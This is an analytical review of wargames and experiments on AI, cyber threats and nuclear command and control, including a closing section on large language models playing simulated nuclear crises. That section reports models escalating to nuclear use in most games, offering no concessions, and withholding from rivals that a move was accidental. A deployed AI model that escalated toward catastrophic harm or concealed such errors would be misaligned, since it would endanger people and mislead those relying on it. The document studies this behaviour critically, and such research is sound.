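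Weiner and Kütt collected data from Princeton students and Washington policy professionals between September and December 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, which hosted the project. Their summary for a 2024 seminar there describes one experiment and two controlled observations. They conclude that the results cast doubt on whether any US president would decide rationally when facing an incoming strike. Neither description gives the number of participants, what the experiment varied, or separate results for students and professionals. In April 2025, Weiner and Kütt deposited transcripts of the sessions and follow-up interviews (*Nuclear Biscuit*, 2025), for release that December. The transcripts could show how early each participant decided, and whether those who launched first asked if the attack was real.

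Some participants felt pressed for time. Weiner told Borger that people wished they knew more but felt they had to decide anyway, and that some seemed to pick an option just to get it over with. But the published summaries do not compare these participants with others who had more time, so it is unclear whether time pressure explains the high launch rate.

The list of options may explain part of the result. All three papers on the president's desk in the Nuclear Biscuit describe strikes, so a participant who wanted to wait had to think of that without prompting, while a siren sounded and an aide asked how the president could face the country after failing to respond. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* reports that in a separate survey experiment by Weiner, more people declined to launch when "don't launch" was listed as an option,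 and that some of those who switched would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths.

The simulation was also meant to persuade. Global Zero, which campaigns to eliminate nuclear weapons, helped to fund it. When it was first shown in Munich in 2020, Weiner said the aims were to raise awareness of the dangers of US nuclear policy and to study how people behave, according to Global Zero's *At Munich Security Conference, World Leaders Experience Nuclear Crisis in VR*. The persuasive aim does not make the launch rate wrong, but a designer with the opposite view might have had the general say that US submarines would survive.

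### The "Hacking Nuclear Stability" wargames

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, studied groups rather than lone presidents and gave them far more time. They ran a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams, at institutions including the US Naval War College, Harvard and Stanford, and in countries including Norway, Argentina and Thailand. About 71 per cent of the players were American, and 56 per cent had at least 15 years of professional experience. About 16 per cent said they had nuclear expertise.

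Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of a fictional nuclear power, Our State, in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour, Other State. In the first scenario, Other State stirs up an uprising in a border region of Our State and claims the territory. In the second, it invades, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first. After each scenario, the team wrote a plan, choosing from a list of 16 actions and explaining its aims. Players also answered surveys individually. No team played the rival, and a team's first plan did not affect the second scenario. Both scenarios together took about three hours.

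The researchers randomly assigned teams to four groups, which differed in two pieces of information. Some teams learned that they had a cyber exploit against Other State's NC3 that would probably cut off that state's ability to launch nuclear weapons. Some learned that Other State had the same kind of access to their own NC3. The handouts described both exploits in nearly identical terms, including doubt about how long the effect would last. The researchers made the attack more powerful than a real one would probably be, to test whether even an extreme cyber threat would change behaviour.

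The treatment was a cyber vulnerability, a cyber weapon, or both. No team received a warning or threat assessment from AI, so the results do not show how far players trust machine advice. The results are relevant because some teams responded to the threat by automating their own forces.

| What the team had | Raised nuclear alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
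| Access to the rival's NC3 only | 41% | 21% |
| Access and a vulnerability of its own | 38% | 11% |
| A vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9 per cent of all teams did, and every one of them had access to the rival's NC3. This contradicted a common prediction that a state afraid of losing control of its weapons would use them early. Among players whose teams had only a vulnerability, 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said it had made them more restrained with nuclear weapons. Some said this was because they doubted that their weapons would work.

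The teams with an exploit were much bolder. In the second scenario, 82 per cent of those with only an exploit used it, as did 92 per cent of those that were also vulnerable. Just over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway. Forty-three teams wrote plans to try to disable or destroy Other State's nuclear forces. Twenty of these relied on the cyber attack alone, 19 combined it with other means such as air strikes, and four left it out. Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in a cyber weapon was more dangerous than fear of one.

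Some of these comparisons rest on few teams. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had fewer than 30 teams, so the nuclear-use rates of 21 and 11 per cent correspond to about six and three teams. Chance would seldom put all nine of these teams in the groups with an exploit, but it could easily explain the difference between six and three. The difference in alert rates in the first scenario, roughly 40 per cent with an exploit and 28 per cent without, could also be due to chance.

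### What raising the alert did

Raising the alert makes forces quicker to use and harder to destroy on the ground. Thirty-three per cent of teams raised it in the first scenario and 81 per cent in the second. In the second scenario, nine times as many teams raised the alert as used nuclear weapons, so most teams apparently saw it as a precaution rather than a step towards nuclear war.

The reasons differed. Teams with an exploit were planning to attack Other State's nuclear forces and seem to have raised the alert in case it retaliated. Almost 90 per cent of them raised it in the second scenario, while teams with only a vulnerability were the least likely to. One team with an exploit planned to alert its forces "to reduce vulnerability to preemption" without using them first. Other State would have seen the alert at about the time its own NC3 came under attack, without knowing about this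 restriction.

Nobody played Other State, so the game could not show whether that state would have raised its own alert in response, or what the players would have done next. After the 1980 false alarms, officials worried that each side's alert would prompt the other to raise its own. A game needs at least two teams to measure that danger, although one with a scripted rival can still measure how readily people raise an alert.

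The exploit also put teams under time pressure, even with no missiles on their way, because it might stop working at any moment. Scholars call this a cyber commitment problem. A state with secret access to a rival's systems can't reveal it as a threat without losing it, so the state has a reason to use that access while it lasts. One team planned to put Other State under a deadline too, by attacking its NC3 and then giving it three hours to withdraw its troops.

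### Why teams gave launch authority to commanders or machines

The vulnerability led some teams to loosen control over their weapons, though it did not make teams launch first. A launch order normally requires a living leader, a working communications link and a crew to receive it. If a rival can cut the link, a leader could launch before that happens, accept the risk of being unable to retaliate, or build more links. The leader could also put launch authority where it no longer depends on the link. Predelegation does this by authorizing subordinates in advance to launch under stated conditions, and automation does it by giving the task to a machine.

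Delegation makes retaliation more certain, but weapons that fire automatically are more likely to go off by mistake. The Nautilus Institute's *cyber operations and nuclear weapons* calls this tension between positive and negative control the "always-never" problem.

Schneider and colleagues quote several plans that did so:

- A team with both an exploit and a vulnerability gave lower-level commanders authority to retaliate after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3, and planned to tell Other State. It did this in the first scenario, before the invasion.
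- A team with only a vulnerability would "protect our NC3 by disabling to bring to an autonomous level".
- Another vulnerable team would announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, had automatic authority to launch if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war.
- One team would stress to Other State that its forces had "dead hand orders", meaning orders to retaliate even if the leadership was dead.

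The triggers in these plans are alarming because some are hard to verify. A nuclear explosion is hard to mistake for anything else, but a commander who has lost contact with the capital may not be able to tell a cyber attack from a broken cable or a software fault. Whether a country has "lost the war" is a political judgement, so an automatic system would need a measurable substitute, such as the fall of the capital.

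A team that delegates launch authority accepts a higher risk of accidental launch to deter an attack. Suppose a rival has a 50 per cent chance of cutting the command links before a launch order goes out, so half of its attacks would go unanswered. The leader gives launch authority to 20 commanders, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of launching by mistake during the crisis. Retaliation is now almost certain, but the chance of an accidental nuclear launch is about 2 per cent. If the chance of an attack was 5 per cent before delegation, delegation would have to reduce it to about 3 per cent just to keep the total risk of nuclear war unchanged. Retaliation would not save the country that had been attacked, so the case for delegation depends almost entirely on deterrence.

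This is presumably why the teams wanted to announce what they had done. A survey experiment described in War on the Rocks examined how people respond to such threats. British members of parliament and the general public read a scenario in which Russia invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on countries that came to help. The researchers suggested that automating a threat could make it more believable, and concluded that we should take seriously the danger of states using automated launch for coercion. If so, the teams were right to expect an effect, but an aggressor could use the same method.

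Adding more links would be safer than delegating launch authority. If four links were independent and the rival had an even chance of cutting each one, an order would still get through about 94 per cent of the time, with no change in who may launch. Schneider and colleagues similarly recommend networks with fewer central hubs and more alternative paths. One player reported that the vulnerability encouraged a return to analogue equipment. But the handout told teams that it was unclear how to fix the vulnerability, which probably made repair look hopeless and delegation more attractive.

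It is also unclear how common these choices were. Schneider and colleagues say that many vulnerable teams turned to predelegation or automation, but they illustrate this with quotations and give no rate for any group, so readers cannot tell how much more often vulnerable teams did this than the others. The teams also never faced the consequences of their decisions. An organiser could have used one more inject to have a commander launch by mistake or an automatic system misread an outage, but neither happened.

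### The Soviet Perimeter system

Some governments have decided in advance what commanders should do if an attack cuts them off from national leaders. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorised some American commanders to use nuclear weapons in that situation. The British prime minister writes letters to submarine captains with instructions for it.

The closest real precedent for the automated plans is Perimeter, a Soviet system that entered service in the mid-1980s and is often called Dead Hand in the West. Outsiders know about it largely from former Soviet officers, including Valery Yarynich, who worked on it. By their account, leaders could activate Perimeter in a crisis. It then checked sensors for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and tested whether its links to the military leadership still worked. If it detected explosions and the links had failed, authority passed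 to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could launch special rockets to fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

According to most accounts, Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter, but the leadership did not adopt it. The system was therefore more cautious than some of the teams' plans. It required both explosions and broken communication links, and it left the last step to people, though a crew that believed its country had been destroyed might not have hesitated long.

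Perimeter may also have made a launch on a false warning less likely. A Soviet leader who received a doubtful warning could activate the system and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if the warning was true and the leadership was killed. The adviser who told Borger to delegate authority to the vice president offered the same reassurance. Delegation can therefore reduce the pressure to launch on warning, but it also adds a risk of accidental launch. Which effect is larger depends on the trigger and on how long the arrangement stays in force.

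AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to delegate the launch decision to machines, now or later. Perimeter's reliance on a human crew fits that view. The wargame teams are weak evidence against it, since players can write "autonomous" on a form without consequence, whereas a real government would have to persuade its own generals. Still, these teams included many experienced professionals, and some of them chose automation within a few hours of learning that their links were at risk.

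### Whether faster processing gives leaders more time

Supporters of AI in early warning hope that it would process sensor data faster and give leaders more time to check and confer, which Hays accepts is possible. Others expect leaders to lose that extra time. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI could speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information. AI Frontiers lists machine speed among the ways AI may already be making people more likely to go to war. *Psychology and the Fragility of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which stress and bias increase a leader's errors and more decision time reduces them. It argues that modern military systems are shortening that time.

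Part of the disagreement is about arithmetic. In a hypothetical attack, missiles land 25 minutes after launch, and launch orders must go out by minute 20 for the defender's silo-based missiles to escape destruction. The satellite alarm reaches the president at minute 5 and the radar report at minute 12. The table shows how the time to decide changes if software delivers both warnings two minutes sooner, and if the rival then fields missiles that arrive four minutes earlier but appear on radar no sooner.

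| | Minutes to decide after the satellite alarm | Minutes to decide after the radar report |
|---|---|---|
| Without the software | 15 | 8 |
| With the software | 17 | 10 |
| With the software, against faster missiles | 13 | 6 |

In the last row the president is worse off than at the start because the missiles are faster. Without the software, the figures would be 11 and 4. The pessimists therefore need to show that the software causes the loss, for instance because rivals speed up in response to it, or because officials who can decide faster come to believe that they should. Neither explanation is implausible, but both concern how states and organisations behave over years, which a single exercise can hardly test.

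Software also can't make a missile rise into a radar's view sooner. It can only shorten the time between the radar detecting the missile and the president hearing about it. If most of the wait for confirmation is spent waiting for the missile to come into view, faster processing mainly gives the president more time with an unconfirmed alarm. The president could use that time to get advisers on the line, but a nervous president could also launch before the radar has reported.

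An exercise could test the narrower question of whether people make better decisions when they have a few more minutes. Little published evidence addresses this. Tao gave every participant the same 105 seconds, and neither the summaries of the Nuclear Biscuit nor Schneider and colleagues report comparing shorter and longer time limits.

Comparing the two studies is not a safe way to judge the effect of decision time, because they differ in other ways, any of which could matter more. About two-thirds of the Nuclear Biscuit's participants launched within minutes, while only 9 per cent of Schneider's teams used nuclear weapons after a long discussion. But the Nuclear Biscuit's participants, who were in virtual reality, believed that 299 missiles were on their way, and each decided alone from a list of three strikes. Schneider's teams faced an invasion and a threat, decided together, and had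 diplomacy and sanctions among their options.

Borger's session weakly suggests that extra time alone may not be enough. Borger lost the first few minutes to the siren and spent the last few frozen, unable to think of anything else to do. Borger would probably have wasted two more minutes at the end, but a radar report or an adviser who was not stuck in traffic might have helped. If some people choose a strike just to end the ordeal, as Weiner suspects, a longer countdown might not delay their decision.

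Researchers could test whether more time improves judgement by giving similar participants the same warning with either 8 or 15 minutes to decide, and recording what they checked as well as what they chose. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the launch rate from 67 to 50 per cent, they would need about 130 people for each time limit. Some sessions should include a false alarm that a careful participant could discover, because a lower launch rate alone would not show that the extra time had improved judgement.

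Exercises could also usefully vary what happens when the countdown ends. In the Nuclear Biscuit, it ends with the loss of the land-based missiles, but the president could still retaliate. Borger in effect removed the deadline by deciding to wait for the first missiles to land. A president willing to lose the silos gains more time than any software in the warning system could provide. An exercise in which the general says this aloud might show how much of the pressure comes from the incoming missiles and how much from the wish to save the land-based ones.

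## Uncertainty about how far a rival has automated

Leaders who trust their own warning system still have to guess how the rival's system will interpret their next move. A human officer might recognise a reconnaissance flight as routine, while software might classify it as preparation for an attack. States keep such software secret, so a leader may not know how much it influences the rival's decisions. In early 2023 the Futures Lab at CSIS, the think tank behind the On the Radar exercises, ran two games to see whether this uncertainty changes what people do in a crisis. *Algorithmic Stability* reports the results.

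### The CSIS games of 2023

The 29 players all had at least ten years' experience in national security. They made decisions for the fictional Green State, which had a treaty with the small Orange State. Orange had a maritime dispute with Purple State, Green's nuclear rival. Green and Purple each had a second-strike capability, meaning each would have enough nuclear weapons left after an attack to retaliate. The organisers invented the countries so that players' opinions of the United States and China would affect their choices less.

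In these 1.5-sided games, the organisers had scripted Purple to escalate in every round whatever the players did, and the players did not know this. The organisers divided the players at random into two groups, which met in separate rooms. Both groups received the same account of the crisis, the military balance and Green's aims. Only the intelligence estimate of Purple's AI differed. The informed players learned that Purple's AI was about level with Green's. The uninformed players knew that Purple had AI, but not how far Purple had built it into its decision-making.

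In the first round, Orange and Purple were in a standoff, and each player chose three responses from a menu of 24. The menu had six diplomatic, six informational, six military and six economic options, graded from 1 (mildest) to 6 (most escalatory).

In the second round, Purple fired about 40 cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange. Half got through, killing as many as 20 of Orange's troops and four military advisers from Green. Purple called the attack limited and threatened broader ones if either country responded. Players then chose a military response and which part of Purple's battle network to hit. The game divided this network, the chain of systems a military uses to find and strike targets, into sensing, communications, data processing, decision-making and weapons.

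By the third round, Purple was waging a large conventional war and had struck Green's intelligence satellites, major early-warning radars and the airfields that housed most of Green's bombers. Green had lost 10 per cent of its air and naval forces, and Purple threatened to use nuclear weapons if Green struck again. Players again chose a response. In both military rounds, they also rated the risk of nuclear escalation from 1 (no risk) to 6 (a large-scale nuclear attack on civilian targets).

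| | Informed players | Uninformed players | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of diplomatic, economic and other responses, round one | Several kinds combined | Several kinds combined | No |
| Average strength of responses, round one | Similar | Similar | No |
| Mildest responses (level 1), round one | 10 | 4 | No separate test reported |
| Mid-level responses (level 3), round one | 14 (36%) | 23 (60%) | No separate test reported |
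| Preferred target in Purple's network | Decision-making | Weapons | No |
| Perceived nuclear risk, rounds two and three | Similar | Similar | No |
| Conventional response, round three | Limited strikes | Stronger strikes | Yes |

Both groups kept their responses below the nuclear threshold, even after Purple had attacked their early-warning radars.

### How the players reasoned

The informed players talked mostly about Purple's human leaders. They assumed that people were making Purple's decisions with some help from AI, and looked for ways to calm the crisis without appearing weak. They also expected Purple's network to be good enough to detect weak signals, and CSIS attributes their greater use of the mildest responses to this expectation.

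The uninformed players used more mid-level moves to test what Purple could do and how determined it was. They believed both sides would be safer if each understood the other's AI. CSIS reports that this group also reached out diplomatically more often. This is consistent with the small number of mild responses only if much of that diplomacy used the stronger diplomatic options available to players.

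By the third round, the uninformed players argued for "escalating to de-escalate". They hoped a heavier conventional strike would make up for what they did not know about Purple and persuade it to stop. The informed players chose limited strikes, which they saw as a signal to both Purple's leaders and its algorithms that there was still a way out of the war.

Ignorance may only partly explain the uninformed players' aggression. The informed players knew from their estimate both how advanced Purple's AI was and that Green was not behind, while the uninformed players knew neither. Some of the uninformed players' aggression may have come from a fear of being outmatched, which they might have felt even more strongly if they had known that Purple was ahead. A third group, told that Purple's AI was better, would have helped to separate the two explanations.

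### How a rival's warning algorithms might misread a move

Both groups wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and sensors to the region, and both worried about how Purple would interpret them. The informed players thought that Purple's strategic warning software might fail to distinguish a show of resolve from deliberate escalation. Some uninformed players feared that Purple would send its own forces to avoid appearing to fall behind. The uninformed players also wanted the extra surveillance partly to find out whether Purple used AI that might misread it. Both groups decided that the information was worth the risk.

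*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2025), a policy note from the Dutch think tank HCSS, also warns that drones and AI-assisted targeting systems may mistake routine actions for hostile ones.

CSIS thinks this particular mistake is unlikely. Software that learns from past events will have many examples of surveillance deployments and very few of wars, so it should treat another deployment as probably harmless. The formula for judging an alarm supports this up to a point. Suppose Purple's software starts with a 5 per cent chance that Green is about to attack, and that extra surveillance precedes 90 per cent of attacks but also occurs in 60 per cent of crises that end without one. Detecting extra surveillance should then raise the estimate only to about 7 per cent.

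The argument depends on how engineers trained the software, as CSIS acknowledges. A program that always predicted peace would almost always be right but useless as a warning system. Engineers often give rare events extra weight in training, or add simulated examples of them. That makes the program more likely to detect a real attack, but it will also overstate how likely an attack is unless engineers correct its estimates afterwards.

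Attacks on Purple's network are a more serious concern. Some players feared that cutting Purple's communications would make poor algorithms worse, because they would go on giving advice based on old information. The loss of contact is also a warning sign. If a sudden loss of contact precedes half of all attacks and occurs in only 2 per cent of other crises, it should raise the same 5 per cent estimate to about 57 per cent. Software that produced that figure would have calculated correctly from the available evidence, even if Green only meant to stop Purple's next conventional strike.

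CSIS warns states against blinding a rival so badly that they set off a "dead hand" system. Cutting communication links alone should not have triggered the Soviet Perimeter system, which by most accounts also required signs of nuclear explosions. But cutting them could have met the conditions one team set for its commanders in the "Hacking Nuclear Stability" wargame.

The informed players wanted to slow the war down by attacking Purple's decision-making layer, and they discussed deceiving the software that helped Purple's leaders understand the crisis. They were more reluctant to attack data processing because large data centres often share sites with civilian power and telecommunications, though CSIS also lists processing among the players' preferred targets. Deception would kill fewer people than bombing a data centre, but players who confused a nuclear rival's software probably could not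 rely on it to recognise their restraint.

This complicates one of CSIS's main recommendations, that states begin talks on arms control for algorithms, including limits on attacking the decision and processing layers of nuclear rivals' networks. Greater openness might prevent the kind of hard conventional response that the uninformed players chose. But the players who knew more about Purple's AI were the ones who discussed deceiving it, so a government might reasonably hesitate to explain how its systems work. It could perhaps disclose which decisions it leaves to people without revealing what data its software uses.

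### Whether the games could have detected a difference

When researchers find no statistically significant difference, there may be no difference, or they may have had too few players to detect one. Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent, while accepting a 5 per cent risk of a false positive. The smallest difference between two group averages that meets both standards is roughly

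(1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

The result is in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual answers spread around the average. The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent limit on false positives and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power, while n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of players in the groups. If the 29 players split into groups of 14 and 15, the result is 2.8 × 0.37, or about 1.04 standard deviations.

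That is a very large difference. On CSIS's nuclear risk scale, 3 means a risk of conventional strikes on nuclear forces, and 4 means a risk of a limited nuclear attack. If not knowing about Purple's AI had moved half of the uninformed players from 3 to 4, their average would have risen by half a point. Assuming the players' ratings had a standard deviation of one point, the games would have had only about a one in four chance of detecting that rise. CSIS would have needed about 64 players in each group to have an 80 per cent chance.

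Even if the averages had been identical, a sizeable effect would have been possible, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would have extended about three-quarters of a standard deviation either side of zero.

The calculation also assumes that players answered independently, which is doubtful because players in the same room discussed the crisis together. If one persuasive former general argued for restraint, several ratings might have fallen at once. Suppose each of the two games had one room per group, of about seven players, and discussion produced a modest correlation of 0.2 between answers from the same room. The smallest reliably detectable difference would then rise to about 1.5 standard deviations. With only four rooms, researchers could not estimate the correlation well.

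The same problem affects the differences CSIS found interesting. Its counts and percentages imply about 77 choices in the first round. Some answers may be missing, since 29 players with three choices each should have made 87. If all 77 choices were independent, chance would produce a gap as large as the one in mid-level responses (36 against 60 per cent) about 4 per cent of the time. But a cautious player probably makes three fairly cautious choices, and with a correlation of 0.3 between one player's choices, the figure rises to roughly 10 per cent. Even with independent choices, chance would produce a gap as large as the one in the mildest responses (10 against 4) about 14 per cent of the time.

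The menu also had six levels of strength, and CSIS highlighted two of them after seeing the results. In a sample this small, at least one level will usually show a noticeable gap by chance.

The stronger conventional response in the third round was statistically significant, but it was one of about six comparisons. Even if AI knowledge had no effect, there would be about a 26 per cent chance of at least one significant result, assuming the comparisons were independent. The result is plausible because it matches the reasons players gave, and it is worth testing in a larger game, but the evidence is too weak to base nuclear policy on.

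With only 29 players, random assignment doesn't guarantee similar groups either. If ten of them had been military officers, for example, there would have been about a one in four chance that one group received at least seven. CSIS acknowledges that age, gender and type of experience could have affected the results and wants future games to include more non-American players.

The CSIS games controlled variables and tested hypotheses much better than most exercises on AI and nuclear weapons, but they fell short of the scale called for in War on the Rocks for wargames designed as experiments. It is hard to recruit enough senior people. CSIS's *The Coming Storm* used just over 60 players with similar experience in three simulations of the war in Ukraine in March 2022. Even with two groups of 30, a comparison would reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or larger.

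### Whether AI is as likely to stabilise as to destabilise

CSIS concludes that AI is as likely to be stabilising as destabilising. It also argues that earlier warnings about AI and escalation relied on literature reviews and illustrative scenarios that nobody had tested, and that better information might calm a crisis by reducing uncertainty. Both arguments are fair, and the games are evidence against the most dramatic predictions. If doubt about Purple's AI had made most players jump to the most escalatory responses, even 29 players would probably have been enough to show it.

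The conclusion still goes well beyond the evidence. To show that an effect is negligible, researchers have to rule out effects large enough to matter. Showing that a difference is smaller than 0.3 standard deviations would require about 190 players in each group.

Purple had AI in both groups, and only the players' knowledge of it varied. Because nobody faced a rival without AI, the results cannot show whether AI made the crisis more or less dangerous. More players would not solve this problem, which CSIS recognises in suggesting that future games add a group with no AI.

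CSIS also does not describe an AI system advising the players, although it suggests that the main risk may lie in how people interact with algorithms during a crisis. Because the organisers had scripted Purple, its software could not misread anything, so the players could not find out whether Green's surveillance flights would have alarmed a real warning system.

The scenario also guaranteed both states a second-strike capability, so the games tested uncertainty about AI under fairly reassuring conditions. Horowitz argues that the relationship between AI and strategic stability will depend fundamentally on second-strike capability. A state can wait when a rival's AI behaves strangely if it is sure it can retaliate, but it has more reason to launch early if it suspects the AI is helping to find its mobile missiles or submarines.

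The clearest difference CSIS found was that players who did not know how Purple used AI hit Purple harder, which also suggests instability. This evidence is weak, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the two outcomes are equally likely.

### Four imagined worlds

On 10 April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, which had also run BOUNDAR(ies), held a scenario exercise in Washington on how AI in nuclear command might affect stability by 2030. More than 60 people took part, including senior officials, technical experts and members of civil society. The institute's *Bridging the Policy, Military, and Technology Fields* (2025) lists among them staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Palantir, and the Pentagon official in charge of NC3. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and Robert Kehler, a former head of STRATCOM, gave opening remarks.

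The designers built four worlds from two uncertainties: how far states would put AI into their NC3, and what international rules would exist.

| World | Use of AI in NC3 | International rules | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stability Zone | Extensive, but barred from changing or recommending target lists | A declaration that most nuclear states have signed | Leaders short of time rely too much on the machines |
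| AI Arms Race | Extensive, with target lists that update in real time | None | Errors and deception spread before people can intervene |
| Human Controlled Stability | Limited to support tasks such as maintenance and logistics | Public promises that are hard to verify | States hedge in secret, and AI creeps into intelligence work |
| Asymmetric Instability | Cautious in the United States and China, aggressive in Russia, Pakistan and North Korea | Weak, because the second group will not cooperate | False alarms, and pressure on cautious states to catch up |

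For each world, facilitated groups examined strategic warning, decision support and adaptive targeting (updating targets as new information arrives). The booklet contains 18 questions. Groups had to describe their world in a sentence, list eight to ten events that could lead to it, and suggest guardrails. They also considered how AI would affect false positives, human oversight and deterrence.

The worlds include several reasons why a state might end up in the position of CSIS's uninformed players. In the arms race, governments deliberately keep their use of AI vague because they think ambiguity strengthens deterrence. In the human-controlled world, states have promised to keep "critical functions" under human control but define the term differently, so one may honestly claim to have kept a promise that another thinks it has broken. Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive, suggested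 another reason after the exercise. He expected AI to "seep into" many NC3 systems over time, including warning and planning, even though their operators distrust it. If that happens, a government may struggle to tell how automated its own system has become, let alone its rival's.

### Exploring a scenario and observing a decision

The booklet asked participants to analyse situations, but no question required them to decide what a state should do next as a crisis developed. A group might have agreed that extra surveillance could alarm a rival's warning software, but players in the CSIS games who had the same worry went ahead with it anyway. An exercise like the institute's can reveal dangers that designers of later games might have missed, but it can't show how people would act on them or how often.

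It can also be hard to separate participants' findings from what the designers had already written into the scenarios. In the AI Arms Race, the booklet states that AI misjudgements can spiral towards catastrophe before people can step in. If a group then named miscalculation as the main risk of that world, its answer would be poor evidence that the risk is real, because the scenario had already supplied it. The booklet also asked participants not to "fight the scenario", a sensible rule for keeping a discussion going, but one that discourages experts from objecting that part of a scenario is unlikely. The Institute for Security and Technology itself warns readers not to treat the scenarios as fact.

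The published results are correspondingly general. In December 2025 the institute's *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* drew three lessons. Strategic stability depends on human control, transparency and shared definitions. No existing framework can credibly certify or verify AI in military systems, much less in NC3. Experts urgently need wargames designed for AI in NC3 to test decision-support tools under stress. The lack of verification is most relevant to the CSIS findings, because a state that promises to limit its automation cannot yet prove to a rival that it has done so.

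The institute then set up an executive committee and four working groups, on competition between states, global perspectives, technical development, and norms and governance. Its *Meet the Executive Committee Members, Working Group Co-Chairs, and Working Group Experts* (2026) reported in June that the project had held half its planned meetings, including one in Washington on 11 May with 83 participants. It described AI integration into NC3 as accelerating in several states, without naming the states or giving evidence. The committee includes Shanahan and Hersman, so its conclusions will not be fully independent of their earlier work.

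The project planned to deliver its final recommendations by late 2026. Cortino (2026) says in *IST at STRATCOM* that the institute's staff discussed emerging findings with practitioners at STRATCOM's deterrence symposium that summer. The meetings listed in the June update were two committee sessions and a plenary, none described as a wargame.

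## What language models recommend in simulated nuclear crises

In most of the exercises and experiments so far, the AI that advised the players was scripted. Tao wrote the false estimate of a 67 per cent chance of attack, for example, and the organisers of BOUNDAR(ies) decided what CasX and DialY would do. A script gives every group the same advice, which makes comparisons easier, but the results may not apply to real systems that would give different advice. Several researchers have put large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, into simulated crises and recorded the models' choices.

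### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn, the model assessed the situation, including its rival's credibility and its own judgement, and forecast the rival's next move. It then announced its intentions and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. The side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a side with a large enough lead won the game.

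| Level reached | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 | Games in which at least one side reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| "Tactical use" or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% | 95% |
| Strategic threat or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% | 76% |
| Full-scale nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% | Not reported |

In the paper, both sides made nuclear signals in 95 per cent of games (20 of 21), and at least one side reached the tactical level in the same percentage. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), calls tactical use less common but also quotes Payne saying that it occurred in 95 per cent of games. These statements are compatible because 41 of the 42 sides made nuclear signals and 32 reached the tactical level, but one side was enough for a game to count towards the tactical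 figure.

"Tactical use" is also a slightly misleading name, because the category covers everything from a limited nuclear strike upwards, including two higher options that are only threats to destroy cities. Payne mentions three such threats made before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If they came in three separate games that ended without nuclear use, the models used nuclear weapons in 17 games, or 81 per cent.

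Full-scale nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lower option, and the game's accident rule, which occasionally made a nuclear-level move more extreme than intended, escalated it to full-scale war. Accidents happened in 18 of the games, and only the side responsible knew the move was unintended. The prompts invited models to consider telling their rival that a move had been unintended, but none did. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing.

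GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. The deadline meant that a losing side had no later chance to recover. It did not require the model to think any faster, so it differs from the time pressure that a president faces. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

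In one of those scenarios, which resembles a strategic warning, the players read that their intelligence agencies were highly confident the rival was about to launch a massive first strike. In one game, Gemini ordered a full-scale attack on the fourth turn. In another, Claude noted that its general briefing rated the intelligence as only moderately reliable, and began by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions.

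### Comparisons with human players

A high rate of nuclear use by models is hard to interpret without knowing what people would have done in the same game. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) makes that comparison for a crisis without nuclear options. In the paper's latest version, 214 national security experts in 48 teams advised the US president during a standoff with Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. They first set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, then responded after it had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated 80 teams for every version of the instructions.

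GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, meaning that the difference was not statistically significant. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. With 48 human teams, the comparison would reliably detect only gaps of about 25 percentage points or more, so the real agreement was probably lower.

All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to use the AI weapon for automated targeting. GPT-3.5 fired on the Chinese boats more often when the researchers added the president's priorities to the instructions, even though those priorities included avoiding escalation.

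The simulated discussions were poor imitations of a real council. Members made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the researchers told the model to make them debate. Describing the members all as strict pacifists or all as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the decisions. The models were therefore unsuitable for studying how confident speakers or senior people influence a group, which the ELN workshop studied with human participants.

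Telling the human teams that the AI weapon was more accurate or less accurate had no significant effect on their choices, although players in the earlier exercise BOUNDAR(ies) had repeatedly asked for accuracy figures. But with about 24 teams in each group, the comparison was likely to detect only a difference of about 40 percentage points or more.

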